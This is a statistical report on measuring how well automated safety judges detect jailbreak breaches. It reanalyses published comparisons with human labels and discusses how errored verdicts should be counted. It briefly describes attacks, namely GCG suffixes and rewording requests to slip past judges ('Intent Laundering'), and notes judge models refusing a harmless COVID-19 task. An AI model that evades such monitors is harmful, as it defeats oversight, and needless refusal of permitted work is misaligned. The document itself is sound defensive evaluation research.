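Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) showed by exact calculation in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* that the simple formula's coverage does not improve steadily as cases are added. At a true rate of 50%, coverage is 95.1% with 17 cases and 90.4% with 18. With 100 cases, it is 95.2% at a true rate of 10.6% and 91.1% at 10.7%.

Their most extreme example applies to a judge with a very low false-positive rate. When the true rate is 0.5%, coverage climbs slowly to 94.5% at 591 harmless cases, then drops to 79.2% at 592. The drop comes from the outcome in which the judge raises exactly one false alarm, which has a probability of about 15%. In that outcome, the upper limit of the simple interval is just above 0.5% with 591 cases but just below it with 592, so the interval no longer contains the true rate. Any method has some jumps like this because counts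 are whole numbers, but the simple formula's are especially large.

Textbooks try to prevent this with rules of thumb, such as requiring at least five expected successes and five expected failures. Brown and colleagues proved that coverage can still fall to 87.5% under this rule, however large the sample is.

The percentile bootstrap's coverage can also change sharply with a small change in true recall. With 100 breaches, its calculated coverage falls from 96% at a true recall of exactly 95% to 88% at 94.9%, because the interval produced when the judge misses two breaches no longer includes the true value.

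Wilson intervals have steadier coverage, but it can drop when the true rate is very close to 0% or 100%. With 20 breaches and a true recall of 99.2%, a single miss gives a Wilson interval that ends at 99.1%, so only a perfect score produces an interval containing the true recall, and coverage is 85%. Clopper–Pearson intervals avoid this problem, and Brown and colleagues propose a modified Wilson interval for rates this extreme. For general use with up to 40 cases, they recommend Wilson or a Bayesian interval with a slightly different prior (Jeffreys). Above 40, they prefer the simpler Agresti–Coull interval, which adds two successes and two failures to the counts and then applies the simple formula.

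### Clusters, paired comparisons and F1

Reliable intervals are harder to get when cases are related. Bowyer and colleagues simulated clustered questions by giving each cluster its own success rate, which varied around the overall rate. In small samples, the clustered versions of the standard methods also had too little coverage. Only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage throughout, although it again assumed the same structure that had generated the data.

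Anglin found in a simulation that ordinary methods can work if they are adjusted for the number of clusters. The clusters were people who had each written several texts, the true rate was about 90%, and the correlation within a person was about 0.1. With 20 people and about 30 texts each, intervals from a cluster bootstrap with pseudo-counts contained the true rate 91.7% of the time. Coverage rose to 94.7% with the hierarchical bootstrap, which also resamples texts within each chosen person. With only about three texts per person, coverage for the cluster bootstrap with pseudo-counts was already close to 95%, and the hierarchical bootstrap's intervals were too wide.

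An adjusted Agresti–Coull interval also reached 94.7% in the 30-text case. The adjustment first divides the number of texts by the variance factor for clusters, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, so 600 texts count as about 154. It then multiplies the result by (1.96/t)², where t is the corresponding value from Student's t-distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of clusters minus one. For 20 clusters, t is 2.09, which reduces 154 to 135. This second step matters much less for a red-teaming set with 100 or more distinct requests.

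Bowyer and colleagues simulated two models tested on the same questions, which is the same problem as two judges grading the same cases. They found that every non-Bayesian method they tried had poor coverage on small sets. But when they fixed the two true rates, the paired version of the simple formula did about as well as the Bayesian method if the rates were equal, and fell behind it as the gap between the rates grew.

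Arawjo disputes the Bayesian recommendation. In Arawjo's simulations, an older formula, the Bonett–Price interval, had better worst-case coverage and ran much faster, while the Bayesian method got worse beyond about 125 cases. The Bayesian method draws 10,000 guesses from its prior and weights them by how well they fit the data, so with more data, fewer of the guesses are probably useful. No bootstrap method reached 95% coverage on paired yes-or-no data, even with 100 cases. Bonett–Price adds one case to each of the two kinds of disagreement, "only A right" and "only B right", before applying a simple formula. For the earlier example of two judges who disagreed on 25 of 500 cases, it gives an interval of 1.0 to 5.0 points, almost the same as the paired bootstrap. The choice of method matters most when the judges disagree on only a few cases.

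For F1, which has no Wilson formula, Bowyer and colleagues ran a simulation that drew random probabilities for the four cells of the two-by-two table. Bootstrap intervals again contained the true F1 less often than they should. The paper's Bayesian alternative adds 1 to each of the four counts, draws several thousand sets of cell probabilities from the Dirichlet distribution with the resulting counts as its parameters, computes F1 for each set, and takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the interval. The same draws give intervals for precision, recall and the false-positive rate.

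Anglin tested F1 with rarer positives, at a prevalence of 10%. With 30 to 100 cases in total, the percentile bootstrap rarely reached even 90% coverage, and with 100 to 300 it was often still below 95%. Adding one invented case to each cell brought coverage to about 95% almost everywhere.

### Large evaluations and the number of cases that counts

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends standard errors based on the central limit theorem for language-model evaluations. Its apparent conflict with these results is mostly about the number of cases. Miller assumes a large number of questions, and Bowyer and colleagues accept the simple formula for benchmarks with thousands of cases. Neither paper favours the bootstrap for a plain average, and Miller considers it unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the metric is complicated.

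Both papers also recommend accounting for clusters and comparing models question by question. On real evaluation results, Miller found that accounting for clusters made the standard error 3.05 times as large on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, but only 1.10 times as large on RACE-H, another reading test. Using the Wilson interval instead of the simple formula would not correct an underestimate as large as the one on DROP.

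Miller suggests that new evaluations contain at least 1,000 questions, based on an example in which detecting a 3-point difference between two models requires 969 questions. A safety judge's validation set could meet that target and still give an imprecise estimate of recall, because each metric's interval depends on its own denominator. For example, if a set of 1,000 cases has only 20 breaches, and the judge catches 19 of them and raises 49 false alarms, recall is calculated from 20 cases and the false-positive rate from 980.

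| Metric | Cases that count | Result | Wilson 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | all 1,000 scored cases | 95.0% | 93–96% |
| False-positive rate | 980 non-breaches | 5.0% | 4–7% |
| Precision | 68 flagged cases | 27.9% | 19–40% |
| Recall | 20 breaches | 95.0% | 76–99% |

Agreement and recall are both 95.0%, but the interval for recall is more than eight times as wide, and labelling another 1,000 harmless responses would not change its width.

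It therefore makes sense to size a validation set by the number of breaches it needs to contain. Anglin calculates that a 95% Agresti–Coull interval of plus or minus 5 percentage points requires 145 breaches if recall is around 90%, and 245 if it is around 80%. If 2% of responses are breaches, finding 145 means labelling about 7,250 randomly chosen responses. Precision is harder to plan for, because the number of flagged cases depends on the judge.

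### Which interval to report

For recall, precision, the false-positive rate and agreement on unrelated cases, Wilson is the sensible default because of its better record on small sets. Some evaluation software already makes this choice: *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026) uses Wilson intervals for proportions such as accuracy. Clopper–Pearson suits cases where falling below 95% coverage would be costly, for instance when a judge must clear a minimum recall before use. (A bootstrap lower bound of 100% after 20 of 20 would clear any minimum.)

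The bootstrap is adequate for a proportion when the metric's denominator contains at least a few hundred cases, including ten or more errors. These thresholds are a judgement, because no simulation shows a sharp cutoff. On small sets, a researcher who needs the bootstrap for F1, kappa or clustered data should add pseudo-counts or use a Bayesian model. They can also report the Wilson intervals for precision and recall beside the F1 interval.

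A 95% interval's coverage applies to that interval alone. In *Confidence Intervals for Evaluation of Data Mining* (2025), 95% intervals for single metrics had about the right coverage on test sets of 3,333 cases, but two intervals were both correct only 90.7% of the time. A claim that a judge has both high recall and high precision therefore needs wider intervals. Using a 97.5% interval for each metric guarantees at least 95% coverage for the pair, provided each interval actually has 97.5% coverage.

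## What comparisons with human labels have found

Several published comparisons of safety judges with human labels give only point estimates. If a paper also reports its counts, readers can calculate Wilson intervals, which sometimes show that a ranking or headline figure is based on very few cases. Confidence intervals don't account for problems caused by how researchers chose the cases, who labelled them, or how closely the cases resemble the responses the judge will grade later.

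### High agreement on mostly harmless responses

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, attacked two Llama models with GCG, a method that appends an optimised string of characters to a harmful request. They tried all 520 requests in the AdvBench collection on each model, which gave 1,040 responses. The first author labelled every response without seeing any automated verdict and counted 48 breaches. Eight automated evaluators graded the same responses. One looks for 37 stock refusal phrases, three are classifiers, and four are grading prompts from earlier papers, run on GPT-4o. In the table below, each evaluator's misses and false alarms come from the paper, and the other columns are calculated from them, with Wilson 95% intervals in brackets.

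| Evaluator | Misses | False alarms | Agreement | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 96.7% | 85% (73–93) | 60% (48–71) |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 97.8% | 94% (83–98) | 69% (57–79) |
| *HarmBench* classifier | 21 | 6 | 97.4% | 56% (42–69) | 82% (66–91) |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 92.3% | 27% (17–41) | 22% (14–35) |
| GPT-4o, 1–5 scale | 16 | 16 | 96.9% | 67% (53–78) | 67% (53–78) |
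| GPT-4o, yes or no | 10 | 12 | 97.9% | 79% (66–88) | 76% (63–86) |
| GPT-4o, 0–10 scale with criteria | 7 | 24 | 97.0% | 85% (73–93) | 63% (51–74) |
| GPT-4o, yes or no with criteria | 9 | 8 | 98.4% | 81% (68–90) | 83% (70–91) |
| Never flags anything | 48 | 0 | 95.4% | 0% | undefined |

The last row is a hypothetical judge that never flags anything, which is not one of the paper's evaluators. It would agree with the labels on 95.4% of responses, compared with 92.3% for OpenAI Moderation, so agreement is a poor measure of how well a judge detects breaches here. The two differ on the 58 responses that Moderation flagged. Moderation is right about 13 of these and the judge that never flags is right about 45, so the paired interval for the gap in agreement is about 1.7 to 4.5 points. The 13 are breaches that the other judge would miss, so someone who cares mainly about misses might prefer Moderation.

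The other seven evaluators all agree with the human labels on between 96.7% and 98.4% of responses, so agreement barely distinguishes them. The *HarmBench* classifier and Llama Guard 3 differ by only four total errors, but one misses 21 of the 48 breaches and the other misses 3. Most of the responses were easy to judge, and all eight evaluators passed 918 of the 1,040. They disagreed on 112, which contained 39 of the 48 breaches.

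The set has too few breaches to show which evaluator is best. Wan and colleagues report the highest kappa, 0.81, for the yes-or-no prompt with criteria, but the confidence interval for that prompt's recall overlaps with the interval for every other evaluator except OpenAI Moderation. The data do support broader conclusions, such as that Llama Guard 3 catches more of these breaches than the *HarmBench* classifier.

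A cutoff chosen after grading can matter as much as the choice of evaluator. The prompt with the 1–5 scale flagged 4.6% of responses when scores of 3 or more counted as breaches, but 1.3% when only a score of 5 counted, as in some red-teaming papers. The stricter cutoff produced 13 or 14 flags for 48 breaches, so recall could not exceed 29% even if every flag were correct.

### A ranking decided by 11 cases

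Mu's study ranks six jailbreak evaluators by their agreement with human labels on two datasets. On one of these, JailbreakQR, which has 400 pairs of a harmful request and a response, JADES came first with 92.3% agreement. JADES splits the request into weighted sub-questions and scores the response on each. StrongReject, which checks for a refusal and then rates how specific and convincing the response is, reached 89.5%, and the *HarmBench* classifier reached 88.3%. Five of the six evaluators need a general-purpose language model, and Mu used the same one for all five, so differences among them come from their methods.

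The percentages correspond to 369, 358 and 353 correct verdicts. The Wilson intervals are 89.2% to 94.5% for JADES and 86.1% to 92.1% for StrongReject. JADES leads by 2.8 points, but the interval for that difference is −1.3 to 6.8 if the two results are treated as independent, so these totals do not establish that JADES is better. Because both evaluators graded the same 400 pairs, a paired comparison could be more precise.

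JADES made 31 errors and StrongReject 42. What matters is how many errors they share, as these examples show (the intervals use the Bonett–Price formula):

| Errors shared | Only JADES right | Only StrongReject right | Interval for JADES's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 39 | 28 | −1.3 to 6.8 points |
| 22 | 20 | 9 | 0.0 to 5.4 points |
| 31 | 11 | 0 | 1.0 to 4.5 points |

With 22 shared errors, the lower end of the interval is just above zero. The ranking of the top two is therefore clearly supported only if StrongReject also misjudged at least 22 of the 31 pairs that JADES misjudged. If their errors were unrelated, they would share about 3. Reporting how many cases both got wrong, for every two evaluators compared, would show whether the ranking is clearly supported. Publishing every verdict would be better, because it would also allow a bootstrap that resamples whole requests.

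JADES also leads on the other set, JailMeter-Eva, with 314 correct verdicts out of 330 against StrongReject's 307. This modestly supports the ranking. JADES comes from the paper that introduced JailbreakQR, so the evaluator and that set's labels might reflect the same assumptions about what counts as success, but JailMeter-Eva comes from a different group. If the results are treated as independent, combining the two sets gives an interval of about −0.3 to 5.2 points for JADES's lead, which still includes zero.

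The difference between the top and the bottom of the table is much clearer. On JailMeter-Eva, the interval for agreement is 92% to 97% for JADES, compared with 81% to 89% for JailbreakBench, a single grading prompt. JailMeter-Eva contains 73 breaches. Only one combination of counts fits the published metrics: JADES caught 67 breaches, StrongReject 65 and JailbreakBench 55, so JADES leads StrongReject in recall by two breaches.

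### Weak categories inside a pooled figure

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, ranks leading models by how easily attackers can get help from them with weapons or cyberattacks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes how the judge behind this ranking, GPT-5.4-mini, scores each response for compliance, relevance to the request and how much of a rubric's listed harmful content it includes. The judge flags a response only if all three scores reach their thresholds. This makes false alarms rare, but the judge misses a breach if it scores the response too low on any one of the three.

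Members of the team labelled 600 responses, and the judge agreed with the final labels on 534 of them (89.0%). It raised 8 false alarms on 354 non-breaches (2.3%) and missed 58 of 246 breaches (23.6%). The paper gives Wilson intervals for both error rates by domain. The table shows the paper's miss rates as recall.

| Domain | Cases | Agreement | Breaches caught | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 80 | 75.0% | 40 of 60 | 67% (54–77) |
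| Explosives | 137 | 89.1% | 38 of 52 | 73% (60–83) |
| Radiological and nuclear | 139 | 90.6% | 37 of 48 | 77% (63–87) |
| Chemical | 108 | 88.0% | 34 of 42 | 81% (67–90) |
| Cyber | 136 | 96.3% | 39 of 44 | 89% (76–95) |
| All | 600 | 89.0% | 188 of 246 | 76% (71–81) |

The pooled figure weights each domain by its number of cases, and biology supplies only 80 of the 600. If the judge had missed all 60 biological breaches instead of 20, pooled agreement would have dropped only to 82.3%. A reader who saw only that figure would have no reason to suspect that the judge had missed every breach in one of the most dangerous domains.

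It is less certain whether biology is harder for this judge. Its miss rate there is 33%, compared with 20% in the other four domains together, but the interval for the difference barely excludes zero, running from about 0.5 to 26 points. Biology was also singled out only because it ranked last of the five domains, and a chi-squared test of whether the five miss rates differ gives a p-value of about 0.11. It would be sensible to label more biological breaches before relying on the judge in that domain. The low agreement of 75.0% in biology is also partly due to the mix of cases. The judge rarely errs on non-breaches, and biology has only 20 of them, while the other domains each have between 66 and 92.

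The pooled figure also combines very different target models. On 400 responses from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the judge agreed with the labels 84.0% of the time. On 200 responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, it agreed 99.0% of the time, but the final labels contain no breaches from those two models, so the judge's recall on them is unknown. Timm and colleagues argue that the judge's misses do not affect the comparison between models because its error rates are similar across them, but the evidence on recall covers only Grok and Gemini, where the judge missed 23% and 25% of breaches, respectively.

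Pooling can also hide the direction of a judge's errors. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu drew about 200 items from each of seven safety benchmarks, half of them harmful, and kept the benchmarks' own labels. This is one of the few comparisons with bootstrap intervals, based on 2,000 resamples. Llama-3.1-8B had an accuracy of 54% and OLMo-2-7B 68%, but they mostly made opposite kinds of error. Llama flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, whereas OLMo flagged 10% and missed 54%. For both models, the bootstrap interval for the difference between these two error rates excludes zero.

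Hu also tested ShieldGemma, a classifier whose policy covers four types of harm. It missed 50.2% of harmful items across six of the benchmarks, including most of those in BeaverTails, which has 14 categories of harm. A user who needs to detect only the four types in ShieldGemma's policy would want a separate result for them.

### Samples chosen by a judge's verdict

Finding breaches by labelling randomly chosen responses takes a lot of work when breaches are rare, so researchers often use a judge's verdicts to choose which responses people will read. The way they choose these responses determines which metrics they can estimate.

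The 6,642 human labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety* cover only responses that one judge, the fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT, had already flagged. People rated 1,437 of them harmful and 5,205 harmless. (The paper gives these shares as 78% and 22%, but the counts work out to 21.6% and 78.4%. The counts also fit the paper's description of the scores, with fewer responses at each higher level of harm.) So about four in five of StrongREJECT's flags in this collection were false alarms. Nobody labelled the responses that StrongREJECT passed, so the data can't be used to estimate its recall, its false-positive rate or how common breaches were.

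The title of *A Coin Flip for Safety* refers to four other judges, which the paper tests on a subset of 2,746 responses with equal numbers of breaches and non-breaches. Their average accuracy, given as 57% in one place and 53% in another, was close to the 50% expected from guessing. Changing the threshold would not have helped much. On responses from Llama-3.1-8B, one judge, JailJudge, scored between 0.48 and 0.64 at ranking breaches above non-breaches, depending on the attack, where 0.5 is chance.

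These figures describe the judges on real breaches and on harmless responses that StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 responses are breaches, and two judges each catch 900 of them but also flag 900 of the 9,000 harmless responses. Each judge is then 90% accurate. If 630 of the false positives are the same for both, the second judge wrongly flags 70% of the harmless responses that the first flagged. If it still catches 90% of the breaches that the first flagged, its accuracy on a balanced sample of the first judge's flags is only 60%.

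A judge can therefore score near chance on such a sample and still be accurate overall. But the study measured how well judges confirm StrongREJECT's flags, so the result is evidence against relying on a second judge for that task. Taking a vote among the judges would not solve the problem either, because on some requests they agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

Timm and colleagues used a less restrictive design. For Grok and Gemini, they aimed for equal numbers of flagged and passed responses, and the 400 labelled cases contain 194 that the judge flagged and 206 that it passed. Of the flagged ones, 188 were breaches (96.9%), and so were 58 of the passed ones (28.2%). As with the *HarmBench* validation set, sampling by verdict preserves these two shares but not recall. If q is the share of all attempts that the judge flagged, v the share of breaches among flagged responses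 and m the share among passed responses, then

recall = qv / (qv + (1 − q)m).

| Share of attempts flagged | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 77% | 4.1% |
| 25% | 53% | 1.4% |
| 10% | 28% | 0.5% |

The paper's overall recall of 76% is close to the figure in the first row because about half of the labelled Grok and Gemini responses were flagged. If the judge flagged only a tenth of all attempts, most breaches would be among the responses it passed, and recall would be about 28%. A full correction would also weight by domain, model and set of requests, because the sample was balanced over those too. These corrections need only the number of attempts in each group, not new labels.

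Reweighting makes recall estimates less precise. For example, a judge might flag 500 of 10,000 responses. If researchers label 200 flagged responses and find 180 breaches, then label 200 passed ones and find 2, they would estimate 450 breaches among the flagged responses and 95 among the 9,500 passed ones, so recall would be 450/545, or 83%. Each of the two misses represents 47.5 responses. The Wilson interval for 2 out of 200 is 0.3% to 3.6%, so there could be 26 to 339 missed breaches and recall could be between 57% and 95%, even before allowing for error in the 450. Extra labels would help most on passed responses, particularly ones that a different judge flags, provided that the researchers record each response's chance of selection.

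### How far the annotators agree

Mistakes in the human labels can make a judge look worse than it is. Timm and colleagues had a second annotator label 120 of the 600 responses and report a kappa of 0.80. If the 120 contained about the same share of breaches as the full set, the two annotators gave the same label roughly 90% of the time, with an interval of about 83% to 94%. The judge matched the original labels on 86.0% of responses, which falls within that interval, so the data cannot show that it disagreed with an annotator more often than another annotator would.

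The 89.0% agreement figure comes from a second round of labelling. Reviewers re-examined the 84 responses on which the judge and the label disagreed, without knowing either verdict, and changed 18 labels to match the judge's verdict. Nobody reviewed the other 516 responses, where the judge and the label agreed. If a review had also changed 18 of those labels (only 3.5%), agreement would have stayed at 86.0%. Reviewing a random sample of the agreed cases would give an estimate of how many of their labels would change.

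Such changes especially affect results for small groups. The original labels included five breaches by GPT-5.5. The judge missed all five, giving a miss rate of 100% with an interval of 57% to 100%. The reviewers reclassified all five as non-breaches. The interval reflected the small number of cases but not the possibility that every label was wrong.

Label errors also distort results more when one class is rare. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports a check of 90 assignments from outside annotators, in which the researchers agreed with 95% of them on whether the response was harmful. If 5% of all 6,642 labels were wrong at random, about 270 of the 1,437 labelled breaches would actually be harmless, because harmless responses are far more common. Even a perfect judge would then reach only about 90% on the balanced subset, but that loss is far too small to explain results near 50%.

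Wan and colleagues used a single annotator, so they could not measure disagreement between annotators, and they call the labels one explicit reference instead of ground truth. They also say that someone who can program can tell whether a piece of code would work but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country as plausible. Adding annotators would not necessarily solve this problem.

### The same judge on different data

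Several of these studies include the *HarmBench* classifier, so its results can be compared across datasets. Mu does not report the classifier's recall on JailbreakQR, but the published accuracy, F1 and false-positive rate imply that the set contains about 210 breaches and that the classifier caught about 180 of them.

| Labelled set | Breaches caught | Recall | Wilson 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HarmBench* validation set (Gao's test) | 263 of 270 | 97% | 95–99% |
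| JailbreakQR (Mu) | about 180 of 210 | 86% | 80–90% |
| AdvBench requests with GCG (Wan and colleagues) | 27 of 48 | 56% | 42–69% |

None of these intervals overlap. If the classifier's true recall on the AdvBench responses were 95%, the chance of it missing 21 or more of 48 breaches would be less than one in a trillion. The interval of 95% to 99% is reasonable for responses like those in the *HarmBench* validation set. More labels of the same kind would have narrowed it without moving it closer to the 56% recall measured on the AdvBench responses.

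Part of the drop comes from one model and one type of request. The classifier caught 17 of 22 breaches on Llama-2 but only 10 of 26 on Llama-3. Of the 16 it missed on Llama-3, 14 were responses to requests for misinformation, such as fake news or fake reviews. Without those 14, recall is 27 out of 34, or 79% (interval 63% to 90%), so something else must also have changed. Wan and colleagues showed the classifier only the first 1,500 characters of each response, which may have cut off some harmful content.

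Different definitions of a breach probably contribute too. The annotator in that study counted fake news as a breach only if it was plausible enough to cause harm, but counted steps towards building a weapon even if they would not work. The classifier is instructed to judge whether the response is an unambiguous instance of the requested behaviour. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only 5 had developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. Without a stated definition, a reader cannot tell whether a miss is a mistake or reflects a different standard.

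Shifts like these can reverse a comparison between models. By the human labels, GCG succeeded 22 times on Llama-2 and 26 times on Llama-3, a difference well within chance. The *HarmBench* classifier counted 23 and 10, which makes Llama-3 look safer, while OpenAI Moderation counted 18 and 40, which makes Llama-3 look more vulnerable. Moderation's count for Llama-3 is high largely because it flagged refusals. Of its 34 false alarms on that model, 32 contained a stock refusal phrase, and most of these were replies to requests about bombs or other weapons.

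Llama Guard 3's results also varied between studies, so the *HarmBench* classifier is not a special case. Llama Guard 3 had the best recall, 94%, in the study by Wan and colleagues, but in Hu's tests it missed 34.5% of roughly 600 harmful items from six benchmarks. Many of those items were toxic dialogue or statements about social groups instead of answers to harmful requests. Hu also found that swapping the letters for "flag" and "do not flag" in the prompt for general-purpose models reversed whether they mostly flagged too much or too little in 4 of 12 tests.

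Attackers can cause such a shift deliberately. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) reworded AdvBench requests to remove openly harmful language, and the average success rate across ten models, as measured by the paper's judge, rose from 3.9% to 87.5%. A judge validated on responses to the original wording would have been tested on few breaches, and would then have to grade many in unfamiliar language.

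The FAR.AI leaderboard uses its judge on some models that were not in the validation set, because developers release new models faster than anyone can label their responses. Its headline results cover Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5. Of these, only Gemini 3.1 Pro was in the validation set, which included older models from the other three companies. The judge may work just as well on the newer models, but confirming that would require labeling some of their responses, including ones the judge passed.

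## How to count cases that yield no verdict

The two-by-two tables so far contain only scored cases. Judges sometimes return no usable verdict, so whoever computes the metrics has to decide how to count those cases. That decision can change recall by more than the sampling error that a confidence interval describes.

### How a verdict goes missing

An errored case is one that researchers attempted but that produced no usable verdict. The judge may refuse to assess harmful text, because developers train many language models to avoid such material. The company that hosts the judge may run a content filter that blocks the call. Sometimes the judge replies, but a script cannot find a verdict in the reply.

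A tight limit on output length can make a reply unreadable by cutting the judge off before it reaches its verdict. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested whether 25 judges kept their verdicts when the instruction was reworded, and gave every judge the same generous limit to avoid this problem. Calls can also time out, or the account can run out of money. Two of the *JudgeSense* judges stopped at 44 and 170 of 260 rows on one task when the account balance reached zero. Rows that were never attempted are not errors and need a separate count.

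The tested system can also fail, for example by returning nothing. *MUSE* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a platform for attacking models over several turns with text, images, audio and video, labels persistently empty outputs "non-responsive" without sending them to the judge. That makes sense when measuring how often a system breaks the rules, since an empty response breaks none. In a validation set, however, empty responses would add correct passes to the judge's results without testing its judgement.

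Some failures don't appear in the results because the script records them as verdicts. A script that searches for "yes" or "no" could read the refusal "No, I can't help with that" as a verdict of no breach. A script that starts from "no breach" and changes it only when it finds a flag records every timeout as a pass. On the responses that Wan and colleagues labelled, a judge whose every call failed would then get the same 95.4% agreement as one that never flags anything.

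### Errors depend on the subject

Excluding errored cases can bias the results as well as widen the intervals, because errors often depend on what the judge has to read rather than occurring at random. One Claude Sonnet model in *JudgeSense* refused 24.7% of its calls on a task that asks which of two passages better answers a query about COVID-19, and none on the other three tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 5.1% on the same task and none elsewhere. The task is harmless, so a plausible explanation is that the virology triggered the providers' safeguards.

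In red-teaming, the most dangerous material is probably the most likely to trigger a refusal or a filter. Wang and colleagues had no verdict for 38 of 6,900 multi-turn attacks, because a content filter blocked the judge and no backup label was available. That is only 0.55%, but these cases were concentrated in the most extreme categories of harm. A long, detailed answer may also be more likely to time out than a one-line refusal. So it is reasonable to expect that errored cases are often true breaches.

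In the validation set for *MUSE*, a content filter blocked the judge on 30 of the 170 responses. People read all 30 and found no breaches: 7 were explicit refusals and 23 contained no usable response. The judge's prompt includes the attacker's harmful goal as well as the response, so the filter probably reacted to the goal. Errors of this kind are therefore little evidence of whether the system complied. The human review is evidence against assuming that errored cases are breaches, but 30 cases are too few to settle the matter. The Wilson interval for 0 of 30 extends to 11%, and other filters may behave differently.

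For full compliance, the judge's published precision of 58% and recall of 94% are consistent with it catching 29 of 31 compliant responses, all among the 140 cases with verdicts. People labelled the other 30 responses, which were blocked, and found no compliance, so these cases don't affect recall. Without those labels, all 30 could have been breaches that the judge didn't flag, and recall could have been as low as 29 of 61, or 48%.

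### The same 200 cases under five rules

Suppose a validation set has 80 breaches and 120 non-breaches, and the judge returns no verdict on 12 of the breaches and 4 of the non-breaches. Adding a row for these cases turns the two-by-two table into a three-by-two table.

| | Ground truth: breach | Ground truth: no breach |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge's verdict: breach** | 62 | 7 |
| **No verdict** | 12 | 4 |
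| **Judge's verdict: no breach** | 6 | 109 |
| **Total** | 80 | 120 |

The four metrics depend on how the middle row is counted:

| Rule for the 16 errored cases | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude them | 62/68 = 91.2% | 7/116 = 6.0% | 62/69 = 89.9% | 171/184 = 92.9% |
| Count all as "no breach" | 62/80 = 77.5% | 7/120 = 5.8% | 62/69 = 89.9% | 175/200 = 87.5% |
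| Count all as "breach" | 74/80 = 92.5% | 11/120 = 9.2% | 74/85 = 87.1% | 183/200 = 91.5% |
| Count all as wrong | 62/80 = 77.5% | 11/120 = 9.2% | 62/73 = 84.9% | 171/200 = 85.5% |
| Count all as right | 74/80 = 92.5% | 7/120 = 5.8% | 74/81 = 91.4% | 187/200 = 93.5% |

The last two rows are the worst and best cases for every metric. The Wilson interval for recall is 82% to 96% if errored cases are excluded, 67% to 85% if they count as misses and 85% to 97% if they count as hits. The first interval doesn't include 77.5%, which recall over all 80 breaches would be if every errored case were a miss.

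The best and worst values of recall differ by 15 percentage points, the share of breaches that errored (12 of 80). With ten times as many cases and the same share of errors, each Wilson interval would be much narrower, but the 15-point gap would remain, because only a lower share of errors can reduce it.

Counting errored cases as "no breach" is especially misleading because the data then look complete. The paper would report n = 200 when only 184 cases had a verdict, and the judge would appear to have made 113 correct passes instead of 109. The four extra passes lower the false-positive rate slightly. In this set, the 12 added misses reduce recall and agreement, so a careful reader might notice a problem. In a set with very few breaches, nearly all the errored cases would count as correct passes, and agreement could rise.

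The judge errored on 15% of breaches but only 3% of non-breaches. Even with this difference, excluding errored cases gives the right recall if the judge would have caught the errored breaches at the same rate as the others. If it would have caught only half of the errored breaches, recall would be 68 of 80, or 85%. Precision and agreement can shift even when the errored cases are no harder than the rest, because excluding them lowers the share of breaches from 40% of attempted cases to 37% of scored cases.

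### What published evaluations do

Wang and colleagues exclude cases without a verdict and report how many remain. In their main experiment, each combination of attack and model has 195 to 200 valid runs out of 200, so the missing runs could change a success rate by at most 2.5 percentage points. Sampling error for a rate near 50% is about 7 points in either direction. Excluding so few runs is therefore harmless, except within the extreme categories where the missing runs are concentrated. In the validation set, however, 30 of the 170 cases have no verdict.

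Stanford AIMS Lab's *h4rm3l* data set also excludes unclear and empty verdicts. It records how six models responded to 113 attack programs combined with 50 AdvBench requests. The summary lists 100% of the cells in a grid of models and requests as observed, but it doesn't give the number of dropped verdicts. Each cell apparently combines results from many attack programs, so many verdicts could be missing even though every cell is filled. Best- and worst-case bounds can't be calculated without the number of dropped verdicts.

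Another option is to give every case without a verdict the same default label. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) studied how models answer harmful questions when they can consult retrieved documents. Claude Opus 4.7 checked whether each of 6,920 responses contained the specific harmful information in a reference answer. This check measured the responses' accuracy, while separate classifiers judged their safety. The label was empty for about 350 responses (5%), and the paper counted these as "false", meaning that the response did not contain the information.

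The effect of the empty labels depends on which test conditions they fell in. When the retrieved document contained the answer, the five models gave the harmful information in 66% of 1,730 responses on average. The true figure could be up to 5 points higher if the empty labels were spread evenly over the four conditions, and as high as 86% if they all fell in this one. A single empty label could also matter for comparing two models, since the published percentages correspond to 143 harmful answers out of 346 for Llama-3.1-8B and 142 for Phi-4.

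A second default in the same study was probably wrong in many cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sorted 4,065 refusals by their reason, and the 4% with an empty label went into the category "other". Indira Saravanan and Fraser reviewed the responses in that category and found that most could count as refusals for safety reasons.

Bellibatlu and colleagues record refusals separately from malformed output and print both rates beside each result. On the COVID-19 task, one Claude Sonnet model refused 24.7% of its calls and gave malformed output on another 22.4%, so almost half of its calls produced no usable verdict. The results table still has n = 500 rows for this model, so a reader who looked only at n would not know this. The paper reports the effect of rewording only when at least 100 items support the estimate.

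#### The defaults in Inspect

Software can determine how these cases are counted without the researcher noticing. Inspect is an evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). According to its *Scoring Policy*, if Inspect cannot read a grader model's output as a verdict, the case is "unscored" and drops out of the denominator. But if the tested model's answer lacks the required format, the built-in scorers that extract answers by pattern count it as incorrect.

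A worked example in the policy has four cases: one correct, one incorrect, one with a scoring error and one with an unreadable verdict. Inspect reports an accuracy of 1 out of 2, lists one case as unscored and records the scoring error separately. This run would finish only if the user had allowed some errors. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* explains that Inspect otherwise stops at the first error in a case. When errors are allowed, the failed cases receive no score.

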